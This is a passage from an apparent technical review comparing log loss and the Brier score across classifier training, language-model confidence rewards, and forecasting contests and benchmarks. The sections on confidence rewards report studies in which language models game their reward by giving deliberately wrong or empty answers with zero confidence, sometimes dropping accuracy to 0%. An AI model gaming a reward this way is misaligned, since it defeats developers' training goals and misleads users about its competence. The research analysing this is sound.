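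When the target was the Brier score, stopping on the Brier score did about as well as the new procedure on all three datasets. The gap was larger when the target was log loss. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the new procedure gave a log loss of 0.983, compared with 1.014 after stopping on the Brier score and 1.015 after stopping on log loss. With WideResNet, the corresponding figures were 0.771, 0.803 and 0.798.

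Berta and colleagues note that the Brier score reacts less than log loss to sharp changes in calibration error. They suggest using the Brier score as a stopping signal for developers who do not want to fit a temperature after every epoch. In the example of the early and late versions, overconfidence raised the late version's log loss by 0.276 (65%) above its refinement error, but raised the Brier score by only 0.020 (15%).

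They also found that how calibration error changed during training depended on the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation. The gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over if the same network is trained differently.

### Selecting by one score and judging by another

Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2004), in *Data Mining in Metric Space*, compared nine performance measures across several kinds of classifier. Squared error, log loss and calibration behaved similarly to one another and differently from ranking measures such as AUC. Boosted trees and support vector machines did very well on accuracy and ranking but poorly on squared error. On these results, log loss is a more natural substitute than AUC for the Brier score when a developer is choosing among finished models, at least before recalibration.

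Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007), in *Classifier Loss under Metric Uncertainty*, studied model selection by developers who don't know which measure others will later apply. The best measure for selection depended strongly on the number of cases available for it, and log loss did best when there were few. Selecting by the final measure is therefore not always best when the validation set is small, for much the same reason that training on log loss can give a better Brier score from a small sample.

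Berta and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test on 196 tabular datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 cases each. They used XGBoost, a simple neural network and a more elaborate one called RealMLP. They randomly split each dataset five times, with 64% of the cases for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. On each split they tried 30 random settings of each method. They used the same validation measure to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, so the experiment tests the two decisions together.

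The main results cover the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases. When log loss was the target, temperature scaling helped on most of these datasets, and so did selecting by log loss after temperature scaling. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after recalibration. Selecting by the Brier score gave about the same log loss as selecting by log loss.

When the Brier score was the target, selecting by the Brier score and selecting by a loss after temperature scaling both did well. Temperature scaling helped the Brier score less than it helped log loss. In a separate test with XGBoost, only the better implementations of temperature scaling improved the Brier score at all, and isotonic calibration did considerably worse than temperature scaling. Isotonic calibration had worked well for Brümmer and Doddington, but they had millions of scores to fit it with.

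The length of training also depended on the measure used to decide when to stop. On average, log loss reached its minimum earliest and the Brier score later. Recalibrating before measuring the loss moved both minimums later. Stopping on accuracy also meant stopping late. One would expect these differences if the rise in log loss comes more from growing overconfidence than from worsening separation.

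On the smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to favour either log loss or its recalibrated version. The recalibrated version was clearly better only from about 10,000 cases, which corresponds to a validation set of 1,600. Berta and colleagues warn that their criterion can overfit small validation sets, and suggest using cross-validation or a more restrained form of recalibration in those cases. On larger datasets, the biggest declines in performance from using the criterion were much smaller than the biggest improvements.

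A dataset of 1,000 cases leaves only 160 for validation, so a single case can affect which model is chosen. If a model gives the true outcome of one case a probability of 0.001, that case adds 0.043 to the average log loss and 0.006 to the average Brier score. For a model with a log loss of about 0.4 and a Brier score of about 0.13, these are increases of roughly 11% and 5%. With 1,600 validation cases, they shrink to about 1% and 0.5%. One surprising case therefore affects the Brier score less, but Skalak and colleagues still found log loss the better guide for choosing a model when data were scarce. Log loss also responds more strongly to real differences between models at extreme probabilities.

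## Language models rewarded for the confidence they state

When asked a trivia question, a language model can write some reasoning, an answer and a confidence such as 0.8, its probability that the answer is right. Developers train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. A program checks the answer and gives the output a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can include the Brier score or log loss of the stated confidence, with the sign reversed so that a lower score or loss gives a higher reward.

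### How a reward differs from a loss

Reinforcement learning needs only the value of the reward, unlike gradient descent on a loss, which needs the loss's slope. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm, the model writes several outputs for the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then makes above-average outputs more likely and the others less likely.

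The reward can therefore train steps that can't be trained by differentiating a loss on the final number. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting agent that searches news articles before it states probabilities. Other models then forecast better when given the trained agent's articles than when given the untrained agent's. Their Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

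The flat regions of the Brier score also matter less when the model writes its confidence as text. Suppose an answer is right, and the model stated a confidence of 0.001 in one sample and 0.1 in another. The Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.81, and the log losses are 6.91 and 2.30. The sample with 0.1 gets the higher reward under either measure, and the difference in reward is not multiplied by q(1 − q). But training can only reinforce confidences that appear in the model's samples.

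Some systems choose from a list of options and use the probability of choosing an option as their stated confidence in it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for such systems, c − p, where p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if not. The algorithm samples each option with probability p, so the expected update is the sum over options of p(c − p) times the slope of ln p. Since p times the slope of ln p is the slope of p, this equals the sum over options of (c − p) times the slope of p, which is exactly a downhill step on half the Brier score.

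Without the subtracted p, the expected reward is the probability of the right option. It is highest when the model puts all the probability on the most likely option, so this reward trains accuracy and produces overconfidence. *SanSi* (2026) gives the same argument and compares the c − p reward with a supervised loss in three pairs of runs. Accuracy was about 72% with both. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was smaller with the c − p reward in all three pairs (0.076 against 0.093 on average).

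The other difference from ordinary forecasting is that the model influences the event that determines its reward. A language model can make its answer wrong by writing nonsense, whereas a weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains. Strict properness does not cover this case, because it compares forecasts of a fixed event.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when the confidence equals p, and it is then

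p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so a better answer always earns more. With log loss in place of the Brier score, the best expected reward is

p − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy, the expected log loss of a perfect forecast. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0 under either reward. Under the log reward, that is more than an honest attempt earns whenever p is less than H(p), which is the case for p below about 0.65.

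| Chance of being right | Correct minus Brier | Correct minus twice Brier | Correct minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, f(q) the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest at q = p, where small changes in q do not affect it, so its slope with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore raises the expected reward as long as being right earns more than being wrong at the confidence stated. For the Brier reward, f(p) − g(p) is 2p, which is never negative. For the log reward, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below about 0.27.

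Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If the reward is λ for a right answer minus a proper loss on the stated confidence, honest confidence is always optimal. Answers more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward if, at every confidence q, the loss for a right answer exceeds the loss for a wrong one by at most λ. For the Brier score that excess is 1 − 2q, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − q)/q), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough.

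*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the condition. If the reward is proper, one need only check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as the stated confidence approaches zero. An unbounded penalty for confident errors therefore does not violate the condition. The log reward fails because it also gives an unbounded penalty to right answers stated with low confidence. One alternative in the paper gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Its penalty for confident errors is unbounded, but the expected reward still rises with the chance that the answer is right.

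Their analysis also connects the Brier reward to the cut-offs of earlier sections. Suppose users act on an answer when its stated confidence q exceeds their own cut-off c, gaining 1 − c if it is right and losing c if it is wrong. If the cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a total weight of 2, the users' total gain is 1 − (1 − q)² from a right answer and −q² from a wrong one. These are exactly the rewards in "correct minus Brier", and both are 0 when q = 0 because no user acts on the answer.

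### Accuracy and confidence trained together

Damani and colleagues tested the Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and average results across six other sets of questions. "Gap" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

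| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier | Gap | Other tasks: accuracy | Brier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correct minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correct minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Correctness, plus classifier trained on log loss | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
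| Correctness, plus classifier trained on Brier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The Brier reward greatly improved the Brier score and reduced accuracy almost not at all. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence overall. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.63 has a Brier score of 0.233, so always stating that number would have achieved 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement over correctness-only training.

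Training with the log reward gave slightly worse accuracy and Brier scores than training with the Brier reward. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the 2.6-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence against log loss.

The last two rows compare the losses when the model being trained does not choose the event it predicts. In both, a second model, a classifier, learns by ordinary gradient descent to predict whether the first model's fixed answers are right. With training on HotpotQA, the two losses gave the same Brier score on that dataset, but log loss did better on other tasks. In a parallel experiment with training on mathematics, the order on other tasks reversed, with Brier scores of 0.34 for log loss and 0.28 for the Brier loss. On the mathematics questions themselves, both classifiers scored 0.15 and the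 model trained on the Brier reward scored 0.17.

Damani and colleagues also took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone, without the correctness term. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was a perfect 0.00. Brier scores of stated confidence are therefore comparable between models only when their accuracies are also considered.

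### Whether models learn to answer wrongly

In theory, the log reward can cause this collapse. It did not do so on HotpotQA, but it did in a toy task by the same researchers, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier reward, the model was right 34% of the time and its average gap was 0.02. With the log reward, it soon gave the invalid answer −1 with confidence 0 almost every time.

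The toy prompt mentioned this answer as a way to abstain, which may explain the difference. Training can only reinforce outputs that the model already writes occasionally. Under the log reward, an honest model whose answers are right with probability between 0.27 and 0.65 still gains from slightly better answers. To exploit the reward, it has to jump to a wrong answer stated with almost no confidence.

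Tan and colleagues found such exploitation on ordinary data sets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their accuracy table includes easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and easy questions from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics data set.

| Reward | Deliberate error pays below | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
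| Correct minus Brier | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct minus twice Brier | 0.50 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct minus log loss | 0.65 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct minus 0.19 × log loss | 0.013 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as one would expect if the model attempts only the questions it can probably answer. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could miss this. On the original HotpotQA questions, with no paragraphs removed, the log reward lowered accuracy by only one percentage point (64.7% against 65.7%), so the loss depends on the data. Damani and colleagues suspect that it also depends on model size.

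The theory does not predict every result. The alternative reward with an unlimited penalty for confident errors never favours a wrong answer, but the model trained on it reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath questions.

### Clipping and the weight of each term

Even the Brier reward can be exploited if its weight, k, is too high. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its best expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and 1 − 1/k. In that range, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0. Any k up to 1 avoids this problem, but k = 2 rewards deliberate errors over honest attempts when p is below 0.5.

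For log loss, a smaller weight lowers the threshold without removing it. In the last row of the table the weight is 1/ln 202, or 0.19, and deliberate errors pay only for answers with less than a 1.3% chance of being right. Clipping the confidence removes this remainder. If ε is the lowest confidence the reward distinguishes, better answers always pay when

k ln((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ 1.

With k = 1/ln 202, this requires ε to be at least 1/203, the limit Tan and colleagues suggest. Clipping alone is not a practical remedy, because with k = 1, ε would have to be 0.27, and the model could only state confidences between 0.27 and 0.73. With the common choice of ε = 0.001, a right answer must be worth at least 6.9 times the weight of the log loss.

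### Holding the answer fixed

A developer can also prevent deliberate errors by excluding the answer from training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write an answer, then treats it as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows, using a pure log reward with ε = 0.001. Because the model can no longer change whether the answer is correct, the reward needs no correctness term.

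Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another open model, on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, left its accuracy unchanged at 63.1%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activations reached a similar gap, 0.019, but a lower AUC, 0.82. The paper reports no Brier scores.

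The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and on such a coarse scale the choice of reward affects which number is best. With the clipped log reward, 10 has a higher expected reward than 9 only if the answer has more than a 97.8% chance of being right. With a Brier reward, the threshold would be 95%. A log-trained model should therefore state 10 less often than a Brier-trained one, even if both assign the same probabilities to their answers being right.

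Damani and colleagues tried a Brier reward in a similar way, training only the confidence and the model's written analysis of its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, this kept accuracy at 62.0% and gave a Brier score of 0.24, compared with a better score of 0.21 from training accuracy and confidence together. They suggest joint training may do better because the two goals help each other, or because a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point.

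### Transfer to new tasks

Confidence training carries over to other questions, but less than the results on the training task suggest. Damani and colleagues' Brier-trained model had an average gap of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere. For Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model, trained on TriviaQA, the gap fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but did not improve on commonsense questions (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although the AUC on the commonsense questions rose from 0.54 to 0.64. On questions with several right answers, the same model's gap fell from 0.532 to 0.178, and training directly on such questions reduced it to 0.106.

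A small average gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be a coincidence. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness stated confidences of 85% to 100% on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated on one commonsense test where about 90% of its answers were right.

### Training on correctness alone

Rewarding only right answers can improve or worsen the Brier score. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, it lowered the HotpotQA score from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. The trained model was almost always certain, so its Brier score equalled its error rate. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and the Brier score rose from 0.41 to 0.46. After correctness-only training on mathematics, the Brier score on other tasks also rose, from 0.46 to 0.49, even though accuracy on them improved from 47.8% to 52.5%. For Qwen3-8B,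 a newer model that was already accurate on HotpotQA, the Brier score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 on that task and stayed at 0.28 on the others.

Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, lowering its Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.35. A model trained on the Brier reward scored 0.23 even when prompted to skip that reasoning.

The model may still contain the information needed for better confidences. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence that reasoning models state with the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads their internal activations. The stated confidences were systematically too high, while the probe had almost no calibration error and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' linear probe did less well, with a Brier score of 0.24 on HotpotQA and an AUC of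 only 0.55.

### Log loss against the Brier score in forecasting

A model asked whether a named event will happen cannot choose the event, so either log loss or the Brier score can serve as the whole reward. Forecasting researchers often choose the Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, uses it to train agents on questions about current events.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 0.202 and the market's prices 0.151. Averaging probably accounts for some of the gain over the untrained model.

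Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared log loss and the Brier score as rewards. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested it on 965 others, changing only the reward. They also tried the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, and two scores from the family with weights c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). They clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

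| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| α = 2, β = 8 (weight near 0.125) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| α = β = 8 (weight near 0.5) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

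Each of the two main rewards gave the best result on its own score, but the difference in Brier score was only 0.0005. Training on log loss achieved 98% of the improvement from training on the Brier score. The main comparison used one run per reward. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores depended on the seed.

The Brier-trained model ranked events better, while the log-trained model was better calibrated. Habib's basketball networks showed the opposite pattern, so neither advantage is a dependable effect of the loss. In a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained forecaster had more information and the log-trained one had less random noise, and this difference held across the seeds. If it holds more widely, averaging several samples should help the Brier-trained model more. The Brier-trained model also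 used more computation, with outputs averaging 1,089 tokens, compared with 454 for the log-trained model.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In forecasting, this division can change the probability that training aims at, under either reward. Ye and colleagues prove that, with large groups, the update acts as if each outcome's true probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

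For a yes/no event, suppose the group's forecasts are all close to q. The slope of a proper loss has size (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and q w(q) if it does not, so the standard deviations of the loss in the two cases have the ratio (1 − q) to q. The weight w cancels, so for every smooth proper score the update moves the forecasts towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the current odds. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are already 0.7, the target is 0.845. The target rises further as the forecasts rise, so they drift towards 1. For events with a probability below 0.5, they drift towards 0.

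Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this bias towards overconfidence with a log reward and a similar one with a Brier reward. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues trained the same agent on each reward, with and without the division. With either reward, the division worsened both the Brier score and log loss, mainly by worsening calibration, while accuracy hardly changed.

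## What forecasts in actual use show

The experiments described so far changed a loss or a reward and compared the results. Published forecasts and prize entries come without such a comparison, but anyone who has the forecasts and the outcomes can still adjust the forecasts afterwards or score them by another rule.

### Australian rain forecasts

Painsky and Wornell adjusted rain forecasts from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. They took 33,134 forecasts from 28–30 April 2016, each giving the probability of more than 2 mm of rain, which fell in 9% of cases. They recalibrated the forecasts with the curve

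q = 1/(1 + e^(−a − bx)),

where x is the Bureau's probability, and chose a and b by minimising log loss on data from January of the same year. The first row of the table is a baseline calculated from the 9%.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Errors at a cut-off of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.303 | 9.0% |
| The Bureau's own | 0.0676 | infinite | 8.98% |
| Recalibrated | 0.0675 | 0.234 | 9.01% |

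On several occasions the Bureau forecast a zero chance of rain and it rained. In a set this large, each case adds only 0.00003 to the average Brier score, but a single one makes the average log loss infinite. The curve avoids this because its input is the probability x, not the logit, so a forecast of 0 becomes 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is always positive. With a = −4, this is 0.018, and a wet day after a zero forecast adds 0.00012 to the average log loss.

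The Bureau told Painsky and Wornell that it typically evaluates its forecasts by squared error and by errors at the 0.35 cut-off. Those measures gave its forecasters little reason to avoid forecasting a probability of zero.

The drop in log loss from infinity to 0.234 does not measure how much the other forecasts improved, because clipping every forecast at 0.001 would also have made the log loss finite. Painsky and Wornell tried neither clipping nor a curve fitted to the Brier score. The nearly constant Brier score is more informative. A logistic curve in x cannot reproduce its input, so the recalibration must have changed many forecasts, yet it did no measurable harm. The difference of 0.0001 is too small to count as a gain. The forecasts cover three consecutive days, and neighbouring stations have similar weather, so the sample contains far fewer than 33,134 independent cases.

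The test also doesn't show what would happen if the Bureau trained a forecasting model from scratch on log loss. Painsky and Wornell fitted two numbers to finished forecasts, and as long as b is positive, the curve, like temperature scaling, leaves the refinement error unchanged. In full training, the loss also affects how the model uses pressure, humidity and every other feature, which can change the refinement error.

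### How often forecasters change rank

Scoring the same forecasts with two different rules shows how much the choice of rule affects a ranking. Bickel (2007) did this in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, using midterm exams taken by 1,030 students over five years of a Stanford decision analysis course. The students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions, and the course graded them by log loss. Bickel recalculated the grades with the quadratic score, which ranks students exactly as the Brier score does.

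On a single yes/no question, the two scores always give the same ranking because both depend only on the probability given to the right answer. With four options, the Brier score also depends on how the student divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If a student gives the right answer 0.6, the Brier score, halved as before, is 0.107 when the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly and 0.160 when it all goes to one wrong answer. Another student who gives the right answer only 0.51 and spreads the rest evenly also scores 0.160. On one exam question, 28% of the class would have been involved in the most extreme mismatch of this kind. Bickel considers such results hard to defend to students and prefers log loss where ranks matter.

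*Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) compared ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The table shows its result alongside Bickel's and those of two 1970 experiments by Staël von Holstein that Bickel re-examined. A rank correlation of 1 means the two scores rank the forecasters in the same order.

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Rank correlation, Brier score and log loss |
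|---|---|---|
| Stock prices, five outcomes, average of ten sessions | 72 | 0.864 |
| Weather, three to eight outcomes | 30 | 0.876 |
| Stanford exam, single questions | 1,030 | 0.906 to 0.999 |
| Stanford exam, all 15 questions | 1,030 | 0.991 |
| World events, 21 yes/no questions | 10 | 0.15 |

Individual ranks can change a lot even when the correlation is high. In the weather experiment, one of the 30 forecasters moved up 11 places when ranked by the Brier score instead of log loss. On a typical Stanford question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by about 5% of the class or more, and on one question by at least 21%.

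Machete (2011) objects that Bickel found that the rankings differed but did not explain why. Among Merkle and Steyvers's forecasters, the rankings changed because of averaging over questions. The spread over wrong answers cannot explain the changes, since each question had only two outcomes. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, ranked third by the Brier score and last by log loss, and four others moved by four places. With 21 questions, assigning a probability of 0.001 to an outcome that then occurs adds 0.33 to the average log loss and 0.05 to the average Brier score. The ten forecasters' log losses spanned 0.59 and their Brier scores 0.22, so one such error could move a forecaster across more than half of the log loss range but less than a quarter of the Brier range.

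The correlation of 0.15 comes from only ten forecasters, too few for a general estimate. The two scores may also have agreed more for the Stanford students because the students knew that log loss would determine their grades and so had a reason to avoid probabilities near zero. Re-scoring keeps the forecasts fixed, so it cannot show what people would have forecast if they had prepared for the other score.

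Broader conclusions were more stable. Merkle and Steyvers also compared each of 624 forecasters with the average forecast on the questions that forecaster had chosen to answer. The average had a better Brier score than 519 forecasters, or 83%, and the share was about the same for log loss. Under a proper score that puts most weight on low cut-offs, the average did better than 333, or 53%.

### March Machine Learning Mania

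Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, switched from log loss to the Brier score in March Machine Learning Mania, its annual contest on the American college basketball tournaments. Entrants submit a probability for every possible game. The contest used log loss when it began in 2014, and the 2022 course notes *Kaggle March Madness Predictions* still warn that pure guesses will probably lead to "a terrible log loss score". *The Competition*, notes on the 2023 contest, says Kaggle is "using Brier scores this year". Kaggle asked for complete brackets in 2024, but *Kaggle Competition*, a guide to the 2026 contest, again gives the Brier score as the metric.

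What entrants trained on did not change so neatly:

- The winners in 2014, in *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014), built their model from betting point spreads and measures of how well teams use each possession.
- Folk, in *2022 NCAA Tournament*, judged a model by its log loss of about 0.59 on the previous year's games.
- An entrant in 2023, in *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, pushed some predictions towards 0 or 1 by hand to improve log loss, and then reported a Brier score of 0.188.
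- Wieland (2025), in *My submission for March Machine Learning Mania 2025*, fitted ratings of team efficiency, a target that is neither of the two scores.
- An entrant in 2026, in *NCAA Tournament Prediction Model*, still gave log loss, 0.540, as the main validation result.

For that last model, the one-way bound guarantees only that the Brier score is below 0.270, and forecasting 0.5 for every game would score 0.25. The model's actual score was probably much better than the bound. A calibrated model that always gave the favourite 0.77 would have a log loss of 0.539 and a Brier score of 0.177.

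Other entrants used the Brier score directly, though often only to fit the last few parameters. The 2023 course notes take a published formula that converts the difference between two teams' ratings into a probability, and refit its one constant by least squares on past games, which changes it from 30.464 to 24.5. This is temperature scaling with T = 1.24, fitted to the Brier score. It lowers the forecast for a team rated seven points higher from 0.77 to 0.73. LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, trained five models and chose their weights in the final average by minimising the Brier score on earlier seasons. LaRock does not state which losses the five models minimised.

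These accounts cannot show whether the Brier score is the better training loss. Entrants choose their own features and models, successful entrants are more likely to write about their methods, and each year has different games. krishnaura45's *Bracket Brain* describes a model optimised for the Brier score that came 53rd of 1,727 in 2025, with a best score of 0.109. A year later, LaRock came 21st of 3,485 with a worse score, 0.120. Even within LaRock's entry, the score was 0.142 on the men's games and 0.099 on the women's.

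The change of score did affect how much an entrant risks by gambling on a result. Suppose a team has a 0.8 chance of winning one of 63 games and an entrant forecasts 1 instead of 0.8. Under the Brier score, the entrant's average improves by 0.0006 if the team wins and worsens by 0.0057 if it loses. Under log loss, the average improves by 0.0035 if the team wins, but becomes infinite, or as large as the contest's clipping allows, if the team loses.

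Adjusting a model's forecasts by hand worsens the expected Brier score if those forecasts are the true probabilities, though LaRock argues that it always does. But entrants compete for places, and a gamble that worsens the expected score can raise the chance of coming first. Bickel notes that proper scores stop being proper for people who care about their rank. The contest's leading entries may therefore include forecasts that the entrants did not believe.

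### Scores on forecasting platforms

The main benchmarks for AI forecasters also use different scores. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a "peer score", which, according to its *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, compares a forecast with the geometric mean of the other forecasts on the same question. The peer score is a relative form of log loss, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

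Platforms have practical reasons for preferring one score over the other. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed scores for an app that trains people to make calibrated forecasts. Greenberg wanted to limit the worst possible score, because one disastrous forecast may discourage users from continuing and because a few outliers make skill slower to measure. The usual quadratic score has such a limit, but it confused users by awarding positive points whenever the right answer got a probability above about 0.29.

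The best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on both ForecastBench and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that in spring 2026 ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval that included zero. The lead had been 20 points a year earlier. The agreement between the two benchmarks is encouraging, but they differ in their questions, forecasters and methods of comparison as well as their scores, so it does not show that either ranking would stay the same under a different score.

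ForecastBench gives its AI systems the market price for some questions, and *The copier line* calculates that simply repeating that price would earn 70.93 on the Brier Index. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points more, and Cassi, an AI system, 5.67 more. In Brier terms, their leads over the market were 0.0173 and 0.0220, with confidence intervals more than 0.03 wide, so sampling error alone could reverse their order. The index also changes over time. The superforecasters' published figure fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score stayed the same, because the reference value used for rescaling had risen. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that high-ranked systems may be combining market prices instead of forecasting independently. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.)

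The preprint *Beyond Brier* scores AI models and superforecasters by log-likelihood. It reports a gain of about 0.09 natural-log units for the superforecasters and almost none for the models, a ratio of roughly 75. The superforecasters' gain remained when both groups were scored on the same questions. This looks very different from parity, but only one round had human forecasts, and the preprint presents the ratio as a measurement from that round, not a general estimate. A direct test would apply log loss to the forecasts that produced the July 2026 ranking.

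### From pretraining loss to a benchmark's Brier score

Language-model developers also use log loss as a substitute when the measure comes from a different task. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text by minimising log loss over its whole vocabulary. Developers would like to use smaller models to predict how a larger one will do on multiple-choice benchmarks, where the measure may be accuracy or the Brier score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) studied this with five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

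To get a benchmark score from the log-probability of the right answer's text, one converts it to a probability, divides by the total probability of all the listed answers, and then computes the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these steps progressively weaken the statistical relationship between a model's scale and its performance. This happens because the division brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers.

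Suppose a larger model gives the right answer's text twice the probability that a smaller one does, but is also drawn to one of the three wrong answers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer's text | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Log loss on that text | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.030, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Right answer's share of the listed options | 0.625 | 0.385 |
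| Brier score | 0.094 | 0.356 |

The log loss improves while the Brier score becomes almost four times as large. The one-way bound still holds, but it is uninformative here because half of 3.91 is 1.95, and no Brier score can exceed 1. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that predicting benchmark results requires predicting how the probabilities of both the right answer and the particular wrong answers change with scale. They found that these probabilities move together somewhat regularly as training compute grows, which suggests that such predictions may be possible.
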